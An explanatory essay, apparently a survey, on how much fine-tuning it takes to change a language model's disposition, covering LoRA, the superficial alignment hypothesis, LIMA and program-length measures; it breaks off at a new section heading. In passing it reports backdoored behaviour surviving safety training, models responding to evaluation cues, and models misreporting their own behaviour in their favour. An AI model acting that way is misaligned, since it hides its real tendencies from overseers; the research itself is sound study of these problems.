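# How Much Fine-Tuning It Takes to Change a Language Model's Disposition

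## What fine-tuning does and what counts as a changed disposition

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model already trained on a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, adapt a model to a field such as law or programming, or give it particular habits. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training, and a few examples can change a model's tone. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning has changed how the model tends to act. A model may pick up a careful expert's vocabulary but still guess exactly as it did before, and its users may not notice for some time.

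To answer how much fine-tuning it takes to change a model's disposition, we have to decide how to measure the amount of fine-tuning and what counts as a change. Both decisions depend on how the training works.

### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the billions of numbers (weights) that determine the model's output, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in books, websites and code. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions like it, because both continuations are common in its training text.

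Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. For a prompt x and a response y, training lowers the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is small when the model gives each token of the example a high probability. The loss does not distinguish tokens that carry the response's substance from those that carry its style. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that SFT must therefore store an example's irrelevant details along with its useful structure.

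Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to give small open models characters such as "sarcastic" or "loving". The chosen responses came from a teacher model that had a written description of the character, and the rejected ones came from the model in training, which did not have the description. The DPO-trained model then went through a round of SFT on 12,000 transcripts in which it reflected on its own character or talked to itself.

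Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't use example responses. Instead, the model writes its own responses, a rule or another model scores them, and training raises the expected score E[r(x, y)] over the prompts x and the model's responses y. In mathematics, the score can be 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method samples several answers to the same problem and makes those that score above average more likely.

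### The LoRA adapter and its parameter count

Full fine-tuning can move every weight in the model. Many experiments on small updates use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the addition. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

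If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, full fine-tuning trains d_out × d_in parameters, while LoRA at rank r trains r(d_in + d_out) (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million parameters and rank-1 LoRA trains 8,192, about one two-thousandth as many. At rank 64, which Maiya and colleagues used, LoRA would train 524,288 parameters for a matrix of this size. A whole model contains many such matrices, so its total is higher. Morris and colleagues put the rank-1 minimum for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, at about 3 million.

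Training a few parameters can change every weight in a layer. At rank 1, A reduces the layer's input to a single number, and B scales one fixed direction by that number. But the product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and it generally shifts all 16.8 million weights. Counting the 8,192 values that training could set doesn't measure how much they changed the model.

### Six measures of "how much"

A fine-tuning run has at least six sizes:

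- the number of different examples
- the number of tokens the model reads or writes in training
- the number of gradient steps, meaning separate adjustments to the weights
- the number of trained parameters
- the size of the weight change, usually a norm of W − W₀
- the number of bits needed to write the update down

A run can be small on one of these measures and large on another. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single maths problem. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as with 1,209 training problems. For some of the single problems they tried, most of the gain may have come from fixing the format of the answers. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths sample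 also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

Fine-tuning on one example can still involve a lot of training. At every step, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to a single maths problem and made eight gradient updates. Their longer runs lasted about 2,000 steps, which comes to some two million sampled answers and 16,000 updates. With a cap of 3,072 tokens per answer, the model may have written as many as six billion tokens about that problem.

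Morris and colleagues, by contrast, trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) and raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used an ordinary amount of data, making three passes over 7,500 problems and sampling four answers per problem on each pass. Scoring an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit, so the run could provide up to 90,000 bits of useful signal, but the 13 parameters could store only 208 bits.

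Even the size of the finished update, in bits, can understate how much training it took to find. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measure an update by its compressed length. To get short updates, they first train a large adapter by RL, then train a far smaller one to imitate it and round the smaller one's numbers. The small adapters kept 84–97% of the large ones' accuracy at roughly one fifteen-thousandth of the size.

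The size of the weight change is a separate measure from the parameter count, and the factor α/r in the LoRA formula exists partly to keep the two independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that doubling the rank r would otherwise roughly double the size of the update, and that dividing by r holds it about constant. The correction is approximate, and from about rank 64 upwards dividing by the square root of r works better. Two adapters can therefore differ eightfold in parameters and still change the weights by about the same amount.

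"A little fine-tuning was enough" is a claim about one of these six numbers, and it's worth asking about the other five.

### What a disposition is

A glass is fragile even when nothing is touching it, because it would break if something struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis of this kind: an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M were C to come about. A model's disposition likewise includes what it would do on prompts and tasks it has not yet seen, so past transcripts alone cannot settle what that disposition is. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) adds two requirements for language models: the tendency should be stable across diverse tasks and independent of accuracy on any one of them.

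Philosophers have found counterexamples to the simple analysis that carry over fairly well to models. Packing material can act as a masker by letting a glass survive a blow, though we would still call the glass fragile. An instruction never to express doubt could likewise mask a model's tendency to express it. Other counterexamples involve mimickers. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it breaks when struck if someone who hates styrofoam hears the blow and tears it up. A stock phrase can mimic candour in the same way. There are also finks, such as a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so that testing the wire creates the property being tested for. A test prompt that tells the model to be honest about the limits of its knowledge risks doing the same.

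Some philosophers reply that the wrapped glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. For anyone testing a model, settling this dispute matters less than stating the conditions under which the model is supposed to show the disposition. For example, "admits uncertainty" is vague, so a tester could instead check whether the model flags its guesses in coding tasks when the prompt doesn't mention uncertainty.

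Three other things look like dispositions. The first is style, or how a response sounds, which can change without changing what the model does. Maiya and colleagues show versions of the same model, trained to be sarcastic, poetic or protective, answering a user who wants to buy steroids. The responses sound very different, but all of them are refusals.

A role is behaviour that the model takes on at someone's request and drops when the request goes away. Maiya and colleagues compare it to how an actor behaves on stage, as opposed to off it. *EigenBench* (2025) crossed five models with five prompted personas and found that the persona explained 79% of the variance in trust scores and the model 21%. The paper interprets the 21% as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts, which seems fair. But since the persona explained much more of the variance, an evaluation under a single prompt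 may mostly measure the prompt.

An ability is what a model can do, whether or not it tends to do it. For example, a model may be able to detect that it is guessing but never mention it. A model can also acquire a tendency without the matching ability. After Sadasivan's small models learned to write "let me reconsider", they recovered from their mistakes less often than before.

Zare (2026) points out in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a model's outputs under the sampled conditions do not identify the disposition that produced them. The same acceptable answer can come from a stable tendency, a reaction to cues that the model is being evaluated, or a shortcut that earned reward in training.

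### The four tests

No single experiment gets round this, but four tests between them rule out a good deal.

- Breadth: does the behaviour appear outside the training topics?
- Context: does it survive changed prompts and framings?
- Duration: does it last through long rollouts, meaning complete runs of a conversation or task, often of many turns?
- Retraining: does it survive further training?

Each test changes something different. The breadth test changes the task, and the context test changes the text around the task. In a long rollout, the model's earlier output accumulates in its input, and its behaviour can drift even though the weights stay the same. Retraining changes the weights. There's no reason to expect a behaviour that withstands one of these tests to withstand the others, and known cases pass some and fail others in several combinations.

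A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Zare points to experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoored behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The behaviour did well on the retraining test even though, by design, it is absent from almost every context. A persona from a system prompt, by contrast, affects answers on any topic, but in Maiya and colleagues' experiments an instruction to stop role-playing and respond naturally often brought back the ordinary assistant.

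The same experiments show that a model can pass in one setting and do less well in the next. Maiya and colleagues let the original model answer a question, then handed the conversation to a trained model with the request "Tell me more". Models trained with DPO alone reverted to the ordinary assistant more often than models that had also been through the SFT round. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a classifier recognised the intended character with an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.66 after DPO and 0.86 after both stages. The test covers only two turns, far fewer than a long rollout. The classifier also works from the text of the response, so it may be detecting manner as much as anything deeper, and a model could pass this version of the context test on style alone.

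Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks a disposition either, because a masker can hide the disposition without removing it. For example, a model that stops flagging its guesses when ordered to sound confident may still have the tendency to flag them. As a control, Zare suggests comparing the trained model with one that behaves identically in the original evaluation because of a prompt. The experimenter disturbs both models, removes the disturbance, and checks whether they recover differently. If they don't, the test has failed to distinguish a disposition from an imitation of one.

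### Why not ask the model?

Asking a model what it tends to do takes much less work than measuring its behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurate the answers are. Across nine behavioural evaluations and twelve models, they measured how often each model misbehaved, gave in or succeeded under various conditions, and asked it to predict those rates. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (r = +0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24. But with the same questions in view, a model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its own behaviour slightly better (+0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched it better still (+0.35). The models' predictions about themselves therefore reflected mostly general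 knowledge about AI assistants.

The errors also tend to be in the models' favour. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below their estimate for a generic agent. When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back, Llama 3.3 70B gave an estimate of 0% for every subject.

This study mostly compares situations within one model, so it doesn't directly show that a model would misreport a change made by fine-tuning. Its closest evidence comes from four models that Blandfort and Pawar trained on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting those particular behaviours, but the training also changed the behaviours, and the models partly described how they had behaved before. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to say "I always say when I'm unsure" as easily as any other sentence, whether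 or not it is true.

Maiya and colleagues study the trained model's choices instead of asking it to describe itself. They tell the model to pick one of two traits and adopt that trait without saying which it picked, and a second model infers the choice from the response. The result still depends on the second model's judgement, but it is based on the trained model's behaviour.

### A model that learned to hedge

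A hypothetical example shows how the tests work together. Suppose a developer wants a model to admit uncertainty and fine-tunes it on 2,000 medical questions with answers written by doctors. The doctors begin with "I'm not certain, but" when the evidence is weak and answer plainly when it is strong. The model hedged in 5% of its medical answers before training and hedges in 40% afterwards.

Then someone sorts the answers into right and wrong and finds that the model hedges in 40% of each group. It has learned how often doctors hedge but not when, so a patient can't use the phrase to judge whether an answer is right. Real models can show the same pattern without special training. On questions about French cooking, Sadasivan found that Google's small model Gemma 4 E2B answered confidently 91.4% of the time when it was right and 90.5% when it was wrong. Counting "I don't know" answers would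 be no safer than counting hedges. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), fine-tuning changed how readily models chose "I don't know" on questions that they answered correctly when that option was missing.

To test breadth, the developer asks for a program that uses an obscure software library. Code rarely opens with "I'm not certain, but", so the model drops the phrase and invents a function name without saying it is a guess. A model with the disposition would have marked the guess in a way that suited the task, perhaps with a note in the code or a request for the documentation. The model would still have passed a breadth test that counted phrases in chat answers, because it uses the phrase as often on history questions as on medical ones.

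The developer adds an instruction to answer in one line with no preamble. The model then drops its hedge and no longer expresses any doubt, although one line has room for "probably", a range, or "unknown".

The duration test is a bookkeeping task of fifty steps. At step 4, the model has to guess which currency a column of figures is in, and it writes that it is not certain. By step 30, it has calculated three totals from that guess and is reporting them as fact. It may still hedge in every message, but it never goes back to check the currency or mentions the doubt in the final report.

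Finally, the developer trains the model further on a few hundred brisk customer-service replies, and the phrase vanishes. That alone would be hard to interpret, because a model with a real disposition to admit uncertainty might also drop the phrase and express its uncertainty in other words. A better test compares how much more often the model hedges on wrong answers than on right ones, before and after the further training. Here the model hedged equally often on both beforehand, so there was no disposition for the further training to remove.

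The model answers yes at every stage when asked whether it admits when it doesn't know something. It would probably have answered yes before the first round of training too.

### Three views of what fine-tuning does

Researchers disagree about what outcome to expect from fine-tuning and why. One view is that fine-tuning brings out what pretraining already taught. In the best-known version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, fine-tuning mainly teaches the model which format and style to use. A second view is that fine-tuning adds a thin layer of behaviour that breaks down under pressure or further training. A third view is that fine-tuning selects one of the many characters a pretrained model can produce, so a little fine-tuning can change a lot at once.

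## The view that fine-tuning only brings out what pretraining taught

The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, the paper's word for turning the model into an assistant, then "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. *LIMA* used 1,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. Developers at the time were training assistants on as many as several million example responses, and often then used reinforcement learning on human ratings.

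A subdistribution of formats is a subset of the ways a base model might continue a text, here the subset where questions get helpful answers. The persona selection model is similar, except that training selects a character instead of a format. Zhou and colleagues also made a testable prediction that if alignment is mostly about style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

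### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues took 750 of their examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote 200 more themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, and picked a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth pass over the data. At 32 examples per step, that is only about 160 to 310 gradient steps.

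Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in 58%. LIMA matched or beat DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL on human feedback, in 65% of cases. It also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to sixteen times as much data did not improve the answers, but filtering the data for quality did.

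*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an early critique on a web forum, objects that the LIMA results include no benchmark tests. This is a weakness because someone choosing the better of two answers may not check whether either is right.

### The same manner from a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did not update any weights in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first measured how much alignment changes a model's choice of words. They had the chat version of Llama 2 write an answer. At each position, they gave the base version the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. At 77.7% of positions, the chat model's token was also the base model's top choice. Across three pairs of base and aligned models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and many of those were stylistic, such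 as "However", "Here" and "Thank".

They then tried to get the same manner from base models with a prompt, a method they called URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt contained a description of a helpful and honest assistant and three example answers. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 4.63 out of 5 from a GPT grader, against 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. The base version of Llama 2 70B also beat its chat version, 4.74 to 4.67, while the weaker Llama 2 7B fell slightly short of its chat version, 4.33 to 4.47. This pattern fits the hypothesis, because a prompt can only bring out what the base model already has.

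The token counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the base model predicted each token with the chat model's answer so far in its input. Once an answer begins "I cannot", most base models will continue with a refusal. Words of refusal and apology were among the tokens that shifted most often, and one such word can determine whether the user gets help. A change in disposition could therefore show up entirely in 5% of the tokens.

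Lin and colleagues didn't claim that prompts could replace fine-tuning everywhere. They thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need it.

### From examples to program length

By 2026 the hypothesis had three kinds of support. Some researchers pointed to how few examples fine-tuning needs, and others to how few parameters it needs to change, as in Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter update or in work on intrinsic dimension. A third group pointed to prompts, which change no parameters. Researchers had no way to compare a thousand examples with thirteen parameters, and nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial" well enough to settle disagreements about the hypothesis.

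*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposed the length of a computer program as the common unit. Its definition starts with a task T, which consists of the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S. For grade-school maths, p is a distribution over word problems, and S(x, y) is 1 if y correctly solves problem x and 0 otherwise.

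A program P takes an input x and produces an output P(x). Its score on the task is its average over the distribution:

score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))], with x drawn from p

The complexity of the task at score d is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d:

C(T, d) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ d }

For 90% on maths word problems this is presumably a very large number, because the program would have to include everything needed to understand English and do arithmetic. Now suppose that the program can also use the weights θ of a language model, and that those weights don't count towards its length:

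C(T, d | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ d }

The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task. A model is (b, d)-adaptable to a task if C(T, d | θ) ≤ b, meaning that some program of at most b bits gets it to score d. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that a pretrained model is (b, d)-adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest, with b relatively small and d relatively high.

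No algorithm can compute these complexities in general, for the same reason that none can compute the shortest description of an arbitrary string. But researchers can find a program that works, and the true complexity is at most the length of that program.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python. They counted a program's length as the length of its script plus any data the script loads, excluding the standard machine-learning libraries, so examples, parameters and prompts can all be measured in the same unit.

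In the data method, the program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model itself compresses the examples. A token to which it assigns probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10. Examples that are very similar to what the model would have written anyway take up very little space.

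In the parameter method, the program contains the finished adapter. Each trained parameter takes 16 bits, so a rank-1 LoRA adapter with 3 million parameters takes 48 million bits, or 6 megabytes. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA saves space by learning how much precision each layer needs. In the prompt method, the program contains a compressed prompt, which the program decompresses and places before each question.

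As with Zhu and colleagues' compressed adapters, the length leaves out the work of finding the program.

### What short programs can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, on English-to-French translation, and on IFEval, whose requests include rules that a script can check, such as "use only lowercase". The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems when prompted with only a minimal template.

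| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (about 0.5 kB) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kB) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | translation | 3,992 bits (about 0.5 kB) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (about 0.6 MB) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3 7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (about 3 MB) | 68.5%, its best |
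| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (about 6.2 GB) | 58.4%, its best |

(BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.)

The 4,358-bit program is about as long as a short paragraph, and most of it is probably boilerplate. The shortest programs mostly used prompts, and the script for a prompting program takes up 3,704 bits. If this was one of them, the examples in its prompt took up only about 650 bits. A program 275 times as long as the 4,358-bit one reached 78.4%, a gain of six points.

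Which method works best depends on the program length allowed. Prompts score best among the shortest programs, training on a subset of the data scores best at intermediate lengths, and adapters score best only among the longest. The three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis are therefore compatible, because each covers a different part of the same curve of score against length.

The 6.2-gigabyte figure for SmolLM3 probably overstates the size of the update needed, so it is weak evidence against the hypothesis. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, which take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the program that reaches the plateau is in effect a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. The maths training set is only about 30 million bits. A program that stored the training set and repeated the same training run should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

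Vergara-Browne and colleagues make much the same argument against an earlier claim that a fine-tuning update amounts to about one bit per parameter. The programs that stored data and those that stored all the weights used different ranges of learning rates, which may be why the shorter programs failed to match the longer ones. The true complexity is probably far below 6.2 gigabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran the experiment on the same models after post-training, in which the developers fine-tune the base model into an assistant. These models scored close to their best with short programs, and lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits improved the scores little. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes high scores reachable and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach them.

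Two things complicate the comparison. First, the developers included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, so the models had already been trained on these tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues added two other tasks to try to separate out this effect. Second, the best score also rose. No program they tried got the pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4% on GSM8K, but the post-trained model reached 82.8%. They treat the end of the first training stage as the end of pretraining, and SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between that point and the start of post-training. Some of the 24-point gain may come from those tokens, so it doesn't clearly count against the idea that fine-tuning only brings out what was already there.

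### Do scores level off after a few examples?

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested whether scores stop rising after a small number of examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power of the number of examples.

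They also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Llama 3 8B nearly stopped making formatting errors after 100 examples, but its reasoning and arithmetic errors kept decreasing as the training set grew to its full size of 7,500 problems. These results match Zhou and colleagues' prediction for style but not for accuracy.

Their comparison of two models, one trained on 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 maths problems, shows how the original study could have missed this. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the maths-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using the prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model 0.24%.

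A further experiment tested Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its training data ended. Each question required combining the news with something else, such as naming the father of the year's most streamed artist. Even with the news in the prompt, the base model answered only 34% correctly. After fine-tuning on the LIMA examples it answered 48%, and after fine-tuning on older multi-step questions it answered 71%. Learning to answer like an assistant thus accounts for at most part of the gain. The experiment doesn't show whether the rest came from a new skill or from an old one that the LIMA examples did not bring out.

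Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also rejects the hypothesis, though he agrees with much of it. In the Interconnects blog post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, which a team keeps for the season while it improves everything around them. He thinks most of what post-training achieves comes from behaviours already latent in the base model. But he objects to the word "superficial". A base model trained by RL on maths problems learns to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores go up on a range of reasoning tests. He considers this a deep change in behaviour, even if the dataset was small.

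Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to both that the hypothesis does not require scores to level off. Their definition includes the target score d, and some tasks may take a great deal of information to gain the last few points. A model that reaches 72% with half a kilobyte of information and needs far more to reach 90% still counts as easy to adapt when the target is 72%.

This reply partly answers Raghavendra and colleagues. Their full maths training set would take up only a few megabytes, compared with terabytes of pretraining text, so a curve that is still rising at 7,500 examples is compatible with a very short program. But accepting the reply means giving up the prediction that made the 2023 version interesting to people who train models. Zhou and colleagues suggested that about a thousand examples would be enough, and for maths they aren't.

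The reply to Lambert doesn't settle much, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues use "superficial" differently than he does. They call an update superficial if it is short, measured in bits, while Lambert calls it superficial if it changes little about what the model does. A very short update can have very large effects. Lambert's sense is the relevant one for deciding whether a model's disposition has changed, and a low bit count isn't evidence either way.

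### Is a new output layer enough?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, defined "superficial" by where in the network the change has to happen. A language model turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x), and its last layer W turns these into a score for each possible next token, W·f(x). Chen and colleagues kept f from the base model and trained only an addition to the last layer:

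(W + ΔW) · f(x)

They trained ΔW to copy the aligned model's next-token probabilities so that it would not learn anything new from outside data. They counted whatever ΔW could capture as superficial, because ΔW changed the model's choice of words but not how the model processed the text.

For Llama 2 7B and 13B, the new output layer reproduced all of the chat version's improvement on tests of toxic and unsafe answers. On average, it reproduced 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 58% on GSM8K. The 7B model's GSM8K score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version.

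In one of their examples, a customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. The base model adds up the prices per dozen and ignores how many dozens she bought. With the new output layer, the model works through the problem step by step and gets all three amounts right, but gives the total as $894. The chat model gives the correct total, $694. The new output layer supplied the step-by-step layout, which improved the model's reasoning but did not correct its addition.

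Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that training a new output layer is a poor way to look for short programs. When they tried it on Olmo3 7B, the programs were long and the scores low. Long programs are expected because an output layer has many parameters. Llama 2 7B's has about 131 million (32,000 possible tokens times 4,096 numbers per position). They also see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a model's last layer can read off directly. A prompt affects every layer, yet few people would call it a deep change.

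That is a good answer to the claim that maths needs more than superficial knowledge, if "superficial" means "short". But it does not refute Chen and colleagues' finding that the chat model does something with numbers inside the network that the base model does not do on the same text. The finding may also depend on the age of the models. In the same experiments, the URIAL prompt got Llama 2 13B to only 17.7% on GSM8K, whereas a half-kilobyte program got Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. The models differ in size and the prompts also differ, but newer base models probably contain much more maths for a prompt to bring out. If so, whether fine-tuning teaches a skill or only elicits it would vary from one base model to the next.

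### What could refute the hypothesis now?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how small b and how large d must be, because they see no principled way to choose, so they study the whole curve instead. This is candid, but it leaves unclear what result would show they were wrong.

If someone finds a task on which a pretrained model needs a gigabyte to do well, a defender can answer that a shorter program may exist, since every measured length is only an upper bound. The 6.2-gigabyte figure suggests that these bounds can be very loose. If the task does resist all short programs, the defender can point out that the claim is about "many" tasks. The forum critic argued that the original 2023 hypothesis, however vague, would be false if its small-data consequence was false. The new version no longer has that consequence.

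The hypothesis is about tasks that are complex without the model, but nobody has measured that complexity, C(T, d), for any of these tasks. It's safe to assume that it is large for maths word problems, but less safe for IFEval, because the scoring script checks only the rules. A program that printed "ok" in reply to every request would satisfy both "use only lowercase" and "do not use commas". An Olmo3 7B with random weights, which had learned nothing from pretraining, could reach 26.6% on IFEval but only 1.1% on GSM8K. Some of the IFEval performance that seems to come from pretraining may therefore only reflect how easy the test is.

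One remedy would be to fix the numbers in advance. A researcher could predict, for example, that a pretrained model should come within five points of its post-trained score using at most 10 million bits, on tasks chosen beforehand. These numbers are arbitrary, but they would make it possible for the prediction to turn out wrong. On the published figures, SmolLM3 would miss this target on GSM8K by a wide margin, though a better program might still meet it.

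A control would also help. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding behaviours that a model has but doesn't normally show. The researchers fine-tune the model for 100 steps while updating only a random fraction of its parameters. They divide the resulting score by the score from updating all of them, which shows how much the restriction hurts. They then do the same with models of similar size that they believe lack the behaviour. If these control models learn it just as easily, quick learning is no evidence that the behaviour was there already. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' only control of this kind is a model with random weights, which shows that pretraining matters but not that it taught this particular ability. A model pretrained on similar text with the maths removed would be a much better control.

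Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a different way to separate eliciting from teaching. They go through the training examples in order and add up how many bits the model needs to encode each answer just before it trains on it. From this total they subtract the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

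EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on answer i before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. The remainder is the information the model absorbed and can use elsewhere. Random labels give a value near zero, since memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

Two models could both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.5 after 1,000 examples, yet absorb very different amounts of information. If the first falls steadily to 0.5 over the first 50 examples and stays there, it absorbs about 38 bits. If the second falls steadily over all 1,000, it absorbs about 750. Their answers would be indistinguishable before training and their scores the same afterwards, but it's natural to say that training elicited an ability from the first and taught it to the second. The measure needs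 care because learning the answer format also produces a quick early drop. Donoway and colleagues' paper consists of theory and toy examples, so it does not show whether training real assistants is more like the first case or the second.

### A score is not a disposition

These experiments all measure scores on a task, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues define as averages over one distribution of inputs. Two programs with the same score can behave quite differently on every input outside that distribution. A disposition includes how the model behaves on those inputs too, so C(T, d | θ) can be tiny for a test of honesty without the model being any more honest elsewhere.

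Even within the distribution, an average gives little weight to rare cases. If one prompt in a thousand gives the model a real opportunity to deceive its user, taking every such opportunity lowers its average score by only a tenth of a percentage point. Donoway and colleagues note that their own measure has the same property, since what a model learns about rare inputs adds little to its expected performance. Giving rare inputs little weight seems right for grade-school maths, but they may be the reason for wanting a disposition.

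Program length also doesn't distinguish a prompt from a change to the weights. The half-kilobyte program for Olmo3 32B reaches its score by the shortest means, and if that is a prompt, the behaviour disappears when someone removes it. Such behaviour is a role, like that of the actor on stage. One could define a disposition as a task, with p covering many topics and framings and S scoring the tendency itself. That would cover the breadth and context tests, at least for the situations the tester included. It still wouldn't cover the retraining test, because S depends only on the input and the output, and two models with identical outputs today can respond differently to further training.

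The LIMA experiments give some early evidence on how well behaviour learned from a small dataset generalises. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training examples, Zhou and colleagues judged 80% of the answers acceptable or better, about the same as on familiar kinds of prompt. The assistant's manner generalised well, but the model was less reliable in conversation. In 6 of 10 live chats, it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. When Zhou and colleagues trained a new version with 30 added dialogues, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The fix took few examples, but someone had to notice the problem and write the right kind.

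Refusals carried over worst. The training set included 13 harmful requests with carefully written refusals. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. In one prompt, a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural". The model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Chen and colleagues later fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the LIMA examples and found that the tuned model gave more unsafe answers than the base model, scoring 0.84 on their measure against 0.66.

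## The view that fine-tuned behaviour is a thin layer that easily gives way

If fine-tuning adds little to what a base model already does, that addition may be easy to remove. Researchers argued for this view in three lines of work from 2023 and 2024. They looked for thinness in the network's neurons, in the tokens of a response, and in the amount of further training that reverses the change. Because all three are called "shallow", it is easy to miss that a behaviour can be thin in one of these respects but not in another.

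### A wrapper around an old ability

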